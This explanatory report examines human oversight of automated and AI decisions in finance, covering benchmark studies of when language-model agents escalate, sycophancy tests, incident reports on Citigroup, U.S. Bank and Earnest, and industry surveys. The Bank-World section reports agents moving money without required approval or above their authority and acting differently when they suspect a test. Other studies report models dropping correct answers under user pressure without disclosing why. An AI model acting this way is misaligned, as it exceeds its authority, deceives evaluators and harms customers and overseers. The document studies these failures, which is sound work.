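Three years before the Italian ban on AI, the New York Stock Exchange temporarily removed human traders from the floor of a largely automated market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), the exchange's parent company announced the closure on 18 March 2020, after several employees tested positive for COVID-19. Floor trading stopped on 23 March and resumed on 26 May with a limited number of traders.

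Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch found in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* that spreads and pricing errors both increased after the closure, relative to a control group of stocks. A spread is the gap between the best price at which someone will buy a stock and the best price at which someone will sell it, which investors pay as a cost of trading. A pricing error is the difference between a stock's trading price and an estimate of its underlying value. UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%.

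The control group is essential because the pandemic was disrupting all stocks, and the US Federal Reserve announced huge emergency bond purchases on the day the floor closed. Suppose the average spread rises from 4 cents to 9 for stocks that used the floor, and from 4 cents to 8 for the control group. If we looked only at the first group, we would attribute the whole 5-cent rise to the closure. Subtracting the control group's 4-cent rise leaves 1 cent.

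*The Post-Floor Closure Debrief*, by the brokerage firm CAPIS, shows roughly how large the other changes were. Even after conditions had improved from March, spreads on the S&P 500 were 53% higher than in January, and 26% fewer shares were on offer at the best prices. CAPIS thought these changes were hard to attribute to any one cause.

The subtraction works only if the crisis would otherwise have affected both groups equally. That might not hold if, for example, one group contained more airlines and banks. Ringgenberg and colleagues also used two different partial reopenings to investigate what the floor contributed. They concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on information. Roesch gave a second explanation, that clients can let floor brokers use some discretion in carrying out an order.

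The exchange's own study found that floor traders narrowed spreads and saved investors millions of dollars a day. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports that the floor sets the exchange apart from its competitors, which gave the exchange a commercial interest in that finding. The same article reports that the exchange's market share did not drop significantly during the closure, so any harm to trading was not enough to drive many customers elsewhere.

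The floor closure is weaker evidence about overrides because floor brokers were not reviewing a model's recommendations, and people could still trade from home. The study mainly shows the value of face-to-face contact and discretion in a market where computers do most of the trading.

### Scoring a fund manager's overrides

A fund that wanted to know whether its managers improve on its model could keep a log of every trade the model proposed and every change a manager made. It could then calculate

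value of an override = return on the manager's choice − return on the model's choice

If the model proposes selling $10 million of a stock but the manager keeps it and the price then falls 4%, the override has cost the fund $400,000 compared with holding cash. The fund can see the results of both keeping and selling the stock, provided its own order would have been too small to move the price much.

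But the fund may need decades of results. To distinguish a real average gain from luck with reasonable confidence, it needs roughly

number of overrides = (2 × standard deviation of results ÷ average gain)²

Suppose a skilled manager's overrides gain 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. The fund would need 1,600 independent overrides to distinguish that gain from luck, which would take about 31 years at one a week. Pooling several managers' overrides would be faster, but the result would apply to the group and not to any one manager. An average can also hide the danger of a single mistake, such as the 2022 Citigroup trade discussed under incident reports below.

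A firm has good reasons to keep such a log private. Recent entries could reveal its strategy to competitors, and clients might stop paying for a manager whose changes lose money, or for a model that its own managers constantly correct. After a large loss, the log could become evidence in a lawsuit. Firms with flattering results have more reason to publish them, so a few published successes would be weak evidence about managers in general. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking several firms to commit to sharing their logs before anyone has calculated the results. Waiting until the trades are too old to be useful to a competitor would help protect the firms' strategies.

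## Tests of when language models hand decisions to people

A fund manager can override a model's trade only if she sees it before the model makes it. A language model that works as an agent, taking actions such as sending payments as well as answering questions, often chooses whether to act or to ask. If it acts when it should have asked, nobody can override it beforehand, and it may be too late to undo the action. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that control a digital wallet, points out that revising the agent's answer does not bring the money back once a payment has settled on a blockchain.

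### The accuracy at which models stop asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when language models hand decisions to people, using eight models, two from each of four families. The models made predictions on four main tasks: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether the lending platform LendingClub had approved an application, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

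Each test had two turns. In the loan task, the language model read a short description of an applicant, such as one asking for $12,000 with a credit score of 712. It usually also received a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that LendingClub approved 91% of applicants with scores above 700. The language model made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose either to implement it or to escalate the case to a person.

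The accuracy of the hints varied by type of case, so the researchers could see how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of its cases.

| Family | Model that acts more readily | Model that escalates more readily |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini: 53% | GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
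| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. These figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

The prompts in this part of the study did not mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a bank that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could lose most of its human review without changing its instructions. With an 80% chance of being right, GPT-5-nano would usually ask a person, while GPT-5-mini would usually act on its own. At the costs used in the section on theory, asking would be the right choice.

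The researchers also ran the test without the hints and compared the accuracy implied by each model's decisions with its actual accuracy. Of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, 201 (66%) showed overconfidence. Averages hid some of the largest errors. GPT-5-mini's decisions implied that it was right 80% of the time on average, close to the actual 78%. But the implied figure was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 too high on one type of Wikipedia comment. A bank that checked only the average would think the model was well calibrated, even as loan officers received many applications the model could have handled.

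The researchers inferred these beliefs from how often the models escalated. A model that tends to escalate when it has no supporting evidence would look underconfident on this measure, even if it would state high confidence when asked.

### Stating the cost and training the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

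| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost statement | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost statement and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned without a cost statement, its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its escalation decisions did not improve. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight.

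Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. If a hint is right 91% of the time and an error costs four times as much as a review, the result is 9% × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in almost 100% of cases, including on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training.

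When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This does little harm at extreme cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and a model that guesses 80% will correctly escalate nearly everything. At a ratio of four, the guess matters a great deal, and the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

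So the near-perfect score is of limited use to a bank. If the bank already knows how accurate the model is on each type of case, it can do the multiplication in ordinary software without using the model to decide whether to escalate. Otherwise, it needs a model that can estimate its own accuracy, which the training did not teach the model to do.

The loan task also differs from lending because the right answer was whatever LendingClub had decided. A model that predicted these decisions perfectly would repeat every bad approval and wrongful rejection the platform had made. The model's confidence would estimate how likely LendingClub was to agree with it, which may differ greatly from the chance that the borrower will repay.

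### Models that ignore the penalty

In another test, models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a stated number of points, and declining to answer scored zero. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is above 99%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

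GPT-5-mini was tested in both studies but responded to costs only in the one by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. There it received an accuracy figure and was asked separately, after making its prediction, whether to escalate. In the exam it had to judge its own chances of being right and could decline only by giving no answer. A bank could test whether the separate question makes the difference by comparing the two formats on its own cases.

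The researchers also asked each model for its confidence and had a fixed rule, instead of the model, decide whether its answer would count. This improved every model's score on the hardest exam, and GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, after scaling for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores remained below zero, the score for never answering. The rule could not correct inaccurate confidence figures. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% on that exam, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

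*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found a similar problem in a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, using questions about which legal ruling applied. When none of the options was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but finding a cut-off that works requires cases with known answers.

### Payments without approval

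The newest models have faced a simpler form of escalation, in a simulated bank where a rule told them when to ask. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In some tasks, the agent worked with a simulated manager and had to get approval through a review queue before moving money. The table covers nine of these tasks and counts only the attempts in which the agent went ahead with the transaction.

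| Model | Attempts | No approval | Wrong amount | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 12 | 5 | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 8 | 5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 0 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650, after reading that its request for a larger payment was still pending. In another attempt at the same task, it waited. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong amounts were less serious, each $20.47 too low.

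Grok never broke the approval rule, but it fully completed only 36.5% of the tasks that involved the manager, compared with 44% for Opus. Grok also played the manager for all four models, which might have made the approval process easier for it to follow. Rupawalla replayed 15 scripted exchanges with GPT-6.1 Sol as the manager, and both versions of the manager handled approvals correctly, which makes such an advantage less likely.

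A bank can prevent this kind of breach without improving the model, by having its payment system reject any transfer that lacks a recorded approval. This would not help when the agent makes a mistake on a task that needs no approval, and an agent that does not notice its mistake has no reason to escalate it. In one task, all four models deducted the processing fees when calculating a customer's refund and then charged the fees again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, and the customer usually lost $344.20.

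The agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* also spent money when they should have stopped. When a simulated seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters.

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In an early version of *Bank-World*, Gemini split a customer's credit into two payments because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". Another agent called an email "likely planted". Rupawalla removed some of the clues that made the tasks look artificial. But an agent that asks for approval because it suspects a test might not ask when handling real payments, so the rate of unapproved payments in real use could be higher than the table shows.

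### Training a second model to decide

A company can train a separate, simpler model to predict a language model's mistakes, rather than rely on the language model to recognise them. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their language model answers whether a post breaks a rule, or reports that the evidence or the rule is unclear. The second model takes the probability the language model gave each possible answer, its stated confidence, and any report that something was unclear. It learns from past cases which combinations tend to go with mistakes.

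With GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, this reduced escalations from 331 under the best standard method to 148, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

The reported costs overstate the saving. Trusting GPT-4o-mini on every post cost $127, or about $0.85 for each of its 150 mistakes. A review cost about 64% of that, or $0.54, so 148 reviews should have cost $80 before adding the cost of any missed mistakes. The reported total is lower because the formula adds only the cost of missed mistakes and then also subtracts the cost of those that reviewers caught, so each caught mistake counts as a saving twice.

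The published figures imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. If each mistake counts once, the total cost is about $123 with the second model, $219 with the standard method and $127 with no review. The second model avoided about 180 unnecessary reviews, a real improvement, but escalation still saved only about $4 compared with no review.

Lenders could gain more, because a review in the earlier lending example costs only 2.5% as much as an error. They could also distinguish unclear evidence from unclear rules. If a payslip is missing, an officer needs to request it, but if an applicant lives on rent from a spare room, the lending policy may not cover that income.

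The method was less reliable on videos in 12 languages. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's escalations from 107 to 80, but its reported costs for the Qwen and Llama models were no lower than those of the best standard method. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking models to reason first made them more confident without improving their calibration. This fits the result for Qwen3.5-9B, which escalated less when it reasoned without knowing the costs.

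The second model needs past cases with known answers. Moderators can label a post as soon as they see it, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) applies a simpler version to underwriting. That version accepts a model's decision to fund or reject only if two measures of uncertainty fall below set cut-offs. The task is closer to lending than moderation is, but the tests used small, old models and financial reports averaging about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), far shorter than a typical loan file.

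### Handing over halfway

The methods so far act only after the model has finished its answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a junior model that can stop partway and pass the task to a stronger senior model. As the junior model writes, software tracks the model's uncertainty about each token and updates an estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the senior model takes over.

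Shaikh tested this on 257 programming tasks. The junior model alone solved 62.3% and the senior model alone solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with the junior model handing over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair wrote slightly less text than the junior model would have alone, because stopping hopeless answers early saved about as much text as the senior model added. The saving in money would be smaller, since the senior model is almost five times as large and each token it writes costs more.

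The senior model could solve 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior model failed, so even perfect escalation would have reached only 83.3%.

Shaikh simulated a junior model that was sometimes wrong without showing any sign of doubt. As the share of its failures that looked like successes rose from zero to 30%, the pair's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A bank that saw its agent escalating less often might conclude that the agent had improved, when it had become worse at recognising its mistakes.

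An agent that investigates money-laundering alerts could hand a case over early, before a false lead misdirects the rest of its work. The programming result is only weak evidence that this would succeed, because the agent handed over to another model, which costs far less than a human investigator, and the researcher could check every answer by running the code. Shaikh also used a fixed threshold in this test, so the test did not cover the paper's more elaborate rule for deciding when to wait for more evidence.

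### When the user objects

A model can also leave a decision to a person by giving up a correct answer when she disagrees. She then makes the final decision without a second opinion that could help her notice her mistake. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models on questions about companies' financial reports. In one version, the user rejected the model's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to try again. In another, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In a third, the user raised no objection, but the model received a profile of the user that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

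| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | Profile favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 |

Zhao and colleagues, who work for the AI company Writer, describe the losses after objections as low to modest. This is true of GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 lost 20 points when the user proposed a wrong answer, and 21 points on a second set of tasks, in which models had to find the relevant documents themselves.

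These are net changes, so they can hide how often a model abandoned a right answer. Asking it to try again also gives it a chance to correct wrong answers, so an analyst can lose a correct figure even when the average score rises. GPT-5.2's score rose from 87 to 91 in the test, which would happen if it abandoned 5 right answers in every 100 questions and corrected 9 wrong ones.

The profiles reduced accuracy much more than open disagreement did. One described a senior analyst who had reported AI assistants for calculating that Palantir's revenue grew by more than 18% a year, and who could decide whether the company kept using an AI tool. Another said that the user's team used a simplified formula to measure how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. The user may want the model to follow the second profile, so some of the lost accuracy is not really a failure, but the model should still say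 which formula it used. When GPT-5.2 answered wrongly after receiving such a profile, it failed to mention the profile's influence 76% of the time.

When another model removed biased information from the profile, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 24% to 61%, still well below its original 83%. Labelling the profile as unreliable raised Opus 4.5's score from 55% to 83%, but a bank can do this only if it knows which information to distrust.

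Some users claim authority instead of arguing about the answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a software task in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused at first to limit a system's connections without a source for the rule. When the user again claimed to be in charge of the policy, Opus made the change, but Sonnet still refused. This is one task outside finance, but it suggests that a bank's agents should check approvals against the bank's own records and never accept a user's word.

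Language models that give investment advice can defer to clients who haven't even argued with them. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that the models' advice depended mainly on how much risk clients said they would accept and largely ignored their wider circumstances. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a finding that models respond to clients' stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers do. A client who says she is comfortable with risk but needs her savings for a house next year may therefore receive a portfolio full of stocks, when a good adviser would tell her that she can't afford the risk.

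Models can probably defend answers to financial questions with one right answer more easily than they can defend advice. To test advice directly, researchers could have a model recommend a suitable portfolio, then have some clients insist on more stocks without giving a reason and others object by revealing a relevant fact, such as a large inheritance. A useful model would keep its recommendation in the first case and revise it in the second. Researchers should also let the model refer the client to a human adviser, and count how often it does so before placing an order it has just advised against.

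## Incident reports: ignored warnings, weak approvals and capped alerts

Tests of language models use invented customers and simulated payments, whereas regulators and prosecutors investigate failures at real firms. Their documents sometimes reconstruct events to the second. Citigroup's mistaken share sale in 2022 and U.S. Bank's limits on money-laundering alerts involved automation simpler than AI, but the student lender Earnest used underwriting models that Massachusetts classed as AI.

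### Citigroup's mistaken trade

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, but entered an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the broker a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's and PRA's *Final Notices* (2024) describe an order-entry program with fixed limits and an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces to sell over the day.

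| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors such orders hands over to another desk because its staff are on leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million as the number of index units instead of the number of dollars |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings; the trader overrides all those that allow it and confirms the remaining order |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm takes over the order, and 284 alerts about oversized orders reach the monitoring screen within six seconds |
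| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position in another system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk that is covering |

The trader checked the size of the order before sending it. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, about $7,684. The price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. The figure was the trader's own entry with a minus sign, so checking it could not reveal the mistake. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

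The pop-up listed 711 warnings but displayed only 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block applied to any basket of shares worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, did not give the basket's value. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

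The length of the list can't fully explain what happened, because the trader then clicked "OK" on a short final box that showed a total of about $196 billion. Habit may have contributed. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed the same pop-up despite a relevant warning, and explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months before that, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

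Automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks cancelled single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the dollar limit was about 12,000 times the average order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one with a $4 billion limit 11 days after the incident. A basket fifty times too large would be worth $2.9 billion, which is below the new limit, so catching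 smaller mistakes could still depend on a trader reading the soft warnings.

The desk covering for absent colleagues usually monitored orders from outside clients. It did not act on the 284 alerts. As share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about one type of suspended order. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

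The trader discovered the mistake through a system that tracked the risk on the firm's trading books. It should have shown a $1.075 billion bet on rising share prices, but it showed a rapidly growing $800 million bet on falling prices. Unlike the field the trader had checked earlier, this system used data from the trades themselves, so it could show that the trader's belief was wrong.

The trader had time to cancel because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day. Even so, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

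The pop-up and the final box did not get enough attention, and escalation failed at both monitoring teams. The trader could override hundreds of warnings with one click, which made the lack of attention worse.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

Citigroup's trader received more warnings than anyone would read, whereas U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its investigators received. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes two monitoring tools. One scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, then raised alerts on the customers or accounts with the highest total scores. The other applied 22 fixed rules.

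The bank set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, as the software's vendor had recommended. That number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. The bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. Under such a cap, whether the bank investigates a customer depends on how suspicious its other customers look that month. The rules also could not raise a new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one, even if the last one had led to a report to the authorities.

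FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes the caps to the bank's wish to employ fewer people. In 2009, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls warned the chief compliance officer that staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". In 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

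The bank knew roughly how much suspicious activity it was missing. From 2007 to April 2012, its investigators reviewed samples of alerts from just below the cut-offs for its rules. In November 2011, staff calculated what share of the past year's sampled cases had led to a suspicious activity report, and the bank responded to the results by ending the tests. FinCEN gives the average share as 50%, while the U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%.

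In the earlier example, where a bank's staff had 1,000 alerts and time to review 200, the last one they checked had a 15% chance of being fraud. At U.S. Bank, about half of the sampled cases just beyond the cut-off should have been reported. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because not every reported case is a crime, but a rate of about 50% is strong evidence that U.S. Bank had too few investigators.

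Alerts further down the ranking are usually less suspicious, so a bank can't use tests just below a cut-off to estimate how much it would find by reviewing everything. Under a 2015 settlement with the OCC, U.S. Bank reviewed several past periods, most of them six months long. The review generated 24,179 additional alerts and led to 2,121 late reports of suspicious activity, covering about $719 million of transactions. About 90% of the additional alerts led to no report, which is normal even for a useful model.

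The caps caused only some of these late reports, because the review also covered high-risk customers and money transfers that the bank had not monitored properly. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts, while the U.S. Department of Justice counts 987 that resulted from removing the caps and widening some of the rules.

The effect of the caps also differed between the two tools. A consultant sampled accounts that had fallen just short of an alert, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 38% of those picked out by the rules and 22% of those picked out by the scoring tool. The consultant also estimated that raising the scoring tool's monthly cap from 500 to 1,000 would have led to 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. If the cap was 500 for all 33 months, investigators would have had to review up to 16,500 more alerts, or about 29 for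 each extra report. The bank might therefore have found more suspicious activity, without hiring anyone, by moving investigators from the scoring tool's alerts to those from the capped rules.

Investigators may have correctly judged every alert they saw, but the caps kept the software from escalating others to them. Compliance staff's concerns about the caps also did not reach people who could have fixed the problem. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, and the chief compliance officer removed the references to them. The OCC had repeatedly warned the bank against basing its monitoring on the size of its staff, but officials who took over the programme in 2012 heard from their predecessors that the regulator knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them.

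The complaint contains the government's allegations, but the bank's parent company accepted a statement of the underlying facts as true in a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Bancorp*, 2018). It also agreed to pay $528 million, less any penalty it paid to the OCC.

### Unrecorded exceptions at Earnest

The third case concerns what employees did with a model's recommendations. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accuses Earnest of unlawful practices in its use of AI. The office's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions. This definition covers much simpler systems than the term suggests, including Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans, a scorecard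 whose variables and weights people had chosen. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted no violation.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. But the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said that underwriters could override decisions and interest rates at their discretion until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. It gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider, but no written guidance on how to weigh them. Some applicants with similar finances received different results.

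For example, an underwriter could offer a discount to an applicant who worked at a top law firm, even if the model's score called for a higher rate. The discount may have been sensible, because such a job suggests a high future income. But an applicant's employer is hard information, so Earnest could have added it to the model, tested whether it predicted repayment and applied the result to every applicant.

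The failure here was in how Earnest controlled overrides. The allegations do not establish whether the overrides made lending decisions more or less accurate. Without records of the exceptions, Earnest would have struggled to find out.

Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence in the US. It did this before they could submit a full application, so underwriters never saw these applicants and could not use their discretion to help them. The attorney general alleged that the rule risked discrimination by national origin.

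US law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, so when Earnest's software failed to generate a reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the application, without any insight into how it had reached that decision. When employees refused applicants themselves, they had to pick reasons from a menu that at times left out factors such as the applicant's type of degree. If the true reason was missing, they chose another. Because Earnest's employees supplied reasons after the decision, their work did not check the model, unlike that of the evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment, who used a model's reasons to find its mistakes.

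The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. If so, the model could have repeated the underwriters' inconsistencies even after the underwriters lost their discretion.

The settlement requires Earnest to record the following for each application: the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and any repayment history. Earnest could then compare loans that underwriters changed with others that had the same score.

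### From one failure to a failure rate

An incident report starts from a failure, so it can't show how often such failures occur or how many errors the same controls caught. Suppose traders at a bank see a pop-up like Citigroup's on 10,000 orders a year, 20 of which contain a serious mistake. They might cancel 19 of the 20 and miss a disastrous one. Or they might miss all 20, with only one causing enough damage for anyone outside the bank to notice. In either case, a regulator would investigate one trade and might write much the same notice, even though the pop-up caught 95% of the mistakes in the first case and none in the second.

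The bank could tell these cases apart by recording how often traders cancel an order after a warning and how many of the cancelled orders were mistaken. It would also have to check a random sample of the orders traders sent despite a warning. Hindsight is another difficulty, because once investigators know an order was wrong, its warnings look much more obvious than they did to a trader who had dismissed similar ones all year.

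The Citigroup and U.S. Bank cases also provide limited evidence about AI. A trader can learn exactly what triggers a fixed $50 million limit, whereas an AI system's warnings and mistakes may be harder to predict. But too many warnings, too few investigators and unrecorded exceptions would cause problems with any kind of software.

U.S. Bank's tests came closer to measuring a failure rate, because they sampled cases that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. They also created evidence against the bank. In 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering controls wrote that a regulator could easily use the tests to argue that the bank should review more alerts. A bank in that position is safer not testing, unless regulators also penalise that.

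## Surveys of firms and rules on human review

Regulators in the EU, the UK, the US and Singapore all expect people to oversee AI. But most of their rules concern whether a person can intervene, and few require banks to check whether intervention improves decisions. Surveys of firms seldom cover this either.

### How much firms let AI decide

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 firms, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed for humans to oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, this is about 13% of all uses. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

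The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October and had 196 respondents, 105 of which answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports what those firms allowed their agents to do. A firm can appear in more than one row.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
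|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% in 2024 was a share of AI uses and the 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, so the two figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. The 2026 figure represents about two firms, and a small broker with one autonomous agent would count the same as a large bank with a thousand. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the most important ones. The share of decisions that agents make alone could therefore be far above or below 2%.

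Firms were most cautious where an agent could move money or settle a customer's case. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. By contrast, 16% used them to send customers automated messages, and 34% expected to within a year.

CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. This gives a very different impression from the UK survey but may not contradict it, because nearly half of the UK firms had an agent that carries out actions within predefined rules, and such an agent has some autonomy. Readers need to know how a survey defined autonomy to interpret its figures.

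### Policies, controls and who is asking

Among the firms that completed the UK survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks or periodic reviews of their systems. Human approval before launch was much more common, but an employee who approves a system can't know whether reviewers will still be reading its output carefully months later.

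Many firms also know little about the systems they buy. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A reviewer at such a firm may know little about where the system tends to go wrong.

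A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries found weaker controls. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that only 18% had fully operational AI governance, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that crosses preset limits. The software companies SAS and Microsoft ran the survey with the research firm FT Longitude. SAS sells tools for managing AI models, so it benefits if banks believe their controls are inadequate. The UK firms had the opposite incentive because they were describing their controls to their own regulators.

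A vendor also ran the poll most often cited on automation bias in banks. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* gives the answers:

| Greatest human risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | 34% |
| Misaligned incentives | 27% |
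| Skills gap | 21% |
| Shadow AI (tools that staff use without approval) | 17% |

The question covered only human factors, so the poll can't show that bankers worry more about inattentive reviewers than about bad models. The lead over incentives could also be due to chance in a sample of this size, even if Wolters Kluwer had chosen respondents at random.

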